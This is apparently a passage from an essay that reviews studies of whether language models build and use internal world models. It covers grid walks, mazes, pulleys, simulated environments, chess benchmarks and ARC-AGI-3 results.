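All of these networks learned from a single domain. Vafa and colleagues also gave their tests to eight general-purpose models, using puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues determined the full seating. But when two different sets of clues allowed the same seatings, it accepted the same further statements after both only 21% of the time. The other seven models did so between 8% and 53% of the time. All eight models are more than two years old, so these figures are weak evidence about current systems, but they show that a model can solve such puzzles without consistently tracking their state.

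*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same gap inside newer models. The researchers placed 16 unrelated words at random in a hidden four-by-four grid, then gave the model a prompt listing the words in the order of a random walk from square to neighbouring square. As the list gets longer, the model's vectors for neighbouring words move closer together, until they reflect the grid's layout. The layout can't come from the training text, because the placement was random.

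Lepori and colleagues tested whether models can use this layout. They call a representation "inert" in a given context if it is readable from the model's activations but has no causal effect on the response. They tested four post-trained models with open weights: three Gemma 3 models, which also accept images, and the text-only OLMo-2-13B. The models reliably named a neighbouring word when they simply continued the walk. They did much worse when the walk was in a user's message, with a few formatting tokens between it and the answer, although the layout was just as readable from their activations.

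A harder task added examples of a rule, such as pairing each word with the word two squares below it, and the models had to apply the rule to a new word. On the four-by-four grid they were right about 40% of the time. For a rule that moved one square, choosing any word that had appeared next to the given word would succeed about 30% of the time. Some models were right more than 75% of the time when the prompt listed each word's coordinates, so the difficulty of the rule does not explain the failures. The models may have failed because their vectors for words in the examples reflected the grid less faithfully than their vectors for the same words in the walk.

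In the experiments by Balcells and colleagues, editing a belief state learned from a prompt did change a model's predictions, but those predictions continued the same sequence of letters. Together, the two studies suggest that a model can use a structure it has just learned from a text to continue that text, but often can't apply it to a different task. Lepori and colleagues inferred this limitation from failures and from the weaker vectors, without editing the layout. Editing the layout would show whether the successful answers depended on it.

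They also tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and smaller versions of both, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Some of these did much better when the words formed a line, but accuracy collapsed on grids. The two Gemini models made almost no errors when the prompt spelled out the layout, and they could usually recognise from the walk alone that it came from a grid of the right size. Written reasoning seems to help a model use a structure once it has put that structure into words, which is different from using the layout in its activations.

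### Mazes, pulleys and simulated worlds

Performance on mazes also depends on how the problem is presented. In *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 80% to 86% of small mazes when the prompt listed which cells were connected, but only 16% to 34% when the prompt showed the maze as a grid. A model that turned both formats into the same internal maze should do about equally well on them. But the gap may arise earlier, if the model can't read the grid accurately enough to build any maze from it. Asking it to convert the grid into a list of connections before solving the maze would separate the two explanations.

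The same study had a more damaging result. When the models answered a series of questions about distances within a maze, their written reasoning covered 96% to 99% of the relevant content, but their answers were inconsistent with one another, as if each question were about a new maze.

In pulley problems, a heuristic can pass for a model of the mechanism. Language models have estimated how much a pulley system multiplies force slightly better than chance, apparently by counting the pulleys. They could often tell a working system from a jumble of parts (an F1 score of 0.8, where 1 is perfect), but not from a connected system that transferred no force to the weight (0.46, which suggests guessing). Counting pulleys works fairly well on ordinary systems, so it takes an unusual one to reveal that a model may not have traced how the rope carries force to the weight.

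The most favourable results come from models trained for the purpose. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) used language models to simulate text-based environments, making them "world models" in the more demanding sense used in reinforcement learning. Across five environments, sufficiently trained models captured coherent dynamics and improved predictably with more data and larger networks. Checking GPT-4o's actions in a simulator before it took them improved its performance on WebShop, a simulated shopping site, by 5.5%.

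The benefits depended on how complex the environment was and how much of the possible behaviour the training covered. That fits the taxi experiment, where random walks covered far more of the city than efficient routes did. The simulators are therefore evidence of what language models can learn from suitable examples, but they don't show that a mixed corpus supplies such examples.

### Chatbots at the chessboard

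Two sceptical essays from 2025 rely heavily on chess. In *LLMs aren't world models*, the programmer yosefk (2025) describes deliberately playing weak moves, which a chatbot has probably not encountered often. The chatbot replied sensibly at first but had lost track of the pieces by the ninth move. He asks why a language model would learn to track them, since this would help predict chess moves or commentary "very marginally, if at all".

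Karvonen's network is a counterexample to yosefk's claim if the claim is about chess games in general. The claim is plausible for a mixed corpus, where it amounts to the worry about dilution. But under the capacity rule, a model can neglect chess and still learn structure that most text depends on, so the chess failures don't refute the argument that modelling text leads to understanding the world, although yosefk says they do.

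His other examples come from programming and image editing. A chatbot told him that the "normal" mode for combining image layers uses no mathematical formula, which is false. He grants that a better prompt would elicit the right explanation, but says this shows only that the model puts the right words after the question. His argument is one-sided because he treats wrong answers as evidence against a world model but doesn't accept right answers as evidence for one. Intervening on the model's internal representations would be a fairer test than any list of right and wrong answers.

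In *Generative AI's crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*, Marcus defines world models as "persistent, stable, updatable" internal representations of entities in some part of the world. He means something like the database in a video game, where a programmer can point to where a character's position is stored. ChatGPT correctly explained to him that a queen can't jump over a knight, but in a reader's game it made that move. The computer scientist Mathieu Acher, whom Marcus consulted, got the reasoning model o3 to make illegal moves after four moves in one game and six in another.

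Marcus's standard is stricter than the modest sense of "world model", which a network could meet by spreading a board over its activations in a form that probes can read and edits can change. He calls the Othello board the only solid result of this kind he has seen, although Karvonen had already published similar evidence for chess. The example of the queen still illustrates well how a model can have a rule in a form that lets it answer questions, yet not apply it when choosing a move. The models in Lepori and colleagues' experiments similarly failed to apply a grid that was readable from their activations.

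These essays draw on a handful of games. Larger tests measure different abilities, depending on what the model receives:

| Test | What the model receives | What it mainly measures |
|---|---|---|
| yosefk's games | The moves so far | Tracking the board and applying the rules |
| *LLM Chess* | The board and the legal moves, on request | Following instructions and choosing good moves |
| *Game Arena* | The current position and the moves so far | Applying the rules and choosing good moves |
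| Familiar and unfamiliar positions | The current position | Applying the rules and choosing good moves |

In *LLM Chess* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025), models played against an opponent that moved at random. Models trained to reason at length won 45.4% of their games on average, and other models won 0.7%. The weaker models lost mostly because they failed to produce a valid action within the allowed number of attempts. They could request the board and a list of legal moves at any time, so these losses are weak evidence about whether they could track a board themselves.

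Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) provide the most relevant test in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*. They collected 500 positions of each of three kinds: positions that had occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of master games, positions reached after ten random moves by each player, and positions with kings and other pieces placed on random squares. They asked several generations of GPT models, along with Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.6, for the best move.

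Every model made illegal moves much more often as the positions became less familiar. Without extended reasoning, the models' play fell to about the level of random legal moves when the pieces were placed randomly. Newer models did better, but progress was slowest on unfamiliar positions. Pleiss and colleagues regard the illegal moves as their strongest evidence of a failure to generalise, because the rules are the same in every position.

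That is reasonable, although the rules may be harder to satisfy on a random board. For instance, if the player to move is in check more often, more normal-looking moves will be illegal. The models also had to decode each position from a compact string of letters and numbers, which may be harder when the string is unusual. A useful control would be to ask the models to list the pieces on each square before moving. If they listed the pieces correctly and still broke the rules, the problem would be in applying the rules.

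*Hallucinations on the Board* (2026), in which models wrote commentary on chess positions, separates these steps to some extent. Open-weight models often put pieces on the wrong squares or misidentified which piece was attacking another. Leading models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, largely avoided such errors. Without tools, however, they described plausible continuations that became inconsistent after several moves. They seem to be much better at grasping a given position than at continuing to update it, which is necessary for tracking a board through a game.

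General claims about language models' chess ability also hide large differences between models. In *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026), leading models played 40 games against each rival. They received the current position but no list of legal moves, and lost if they proposed four illegal moves in a row. Gemini 3 Pro Preview was rated 1325 and Claude Opus 4.5 was rated 236. On the usual Elo scale, Gemini should therefore score over 99% against Claude. Both are general-purpose models of about the same age, so chess skill at this level probably depends on training choices that vary between developers, which makes it a poor measure of what a model learns from predicting text.

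### What a failure can show

Defenders of world models can reply that a network may fail on one route to an answer and still have a world model. The chess probes support this, because the board in the activations was usually right even when the network made an illegal move. The objection still partly holds, because a board that the network ignores is not a world model in the sense that requires use, at least on that move. Defenders can still claim that a network can have a world model that controls its output on some inputs but not on others.

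People's knowledge is patchy too. yosefk admits that programmers may analyse an algorithm well in an interview and badly at work, but he expects they would get it right at work if enough money depended on it. Extended reasoning is perhaps the closest equivalent for a language model, and it helps. But Pleiss and colleagues found that each additional token of reasoning brought a smaller relative gain when positions were unfamiliar.

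Low scores on chess puzzles don't show that a language model has no model of the board, since people who have one also miss many puzzles. In Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025), models have to find the only good move in a new position, and the best model solved fewer than 40% when the test came out. Five experienced players, given samples of 20 puzzles, solved between 40% and 75%. Illegal moves, however, do show gaps in language models' knowledge that people usually don't have. Models still make them when given the full position, while experienced players who can see the board seldom do.

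The remaining reply is that larger and newer systems do better, and evidence cited by sceptics can become outdated within months. Pleiss and colleagues cite ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which AI agents must work out how unfamiliar games work by playing them, as evidence of persistent limitations because leading models scored below 1% at its release. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, the best score in March 2026 was 0.50%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. The earlier score was therefore not a permanent limit of language models.

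The higher score shows that the system can behave as though it has worked out many of the games, but not how it does so. An agent could build an internal model of each game, keep its model in written notes, or rely on exploration strategies that work in most games. The score also doesn't isolate the effect of text, because leading systems also learn from images and reinforcement learning. To find out what text contributes, researchers could describe a new game in words to a base model trained only on text, have it predict what happens next, and edit the game state represented in its activations. If its predictions then followed the game's rules and the edited state over many moves, including in positions unlike any in the prompt, the model would have a coherent representation of the game and be using it.
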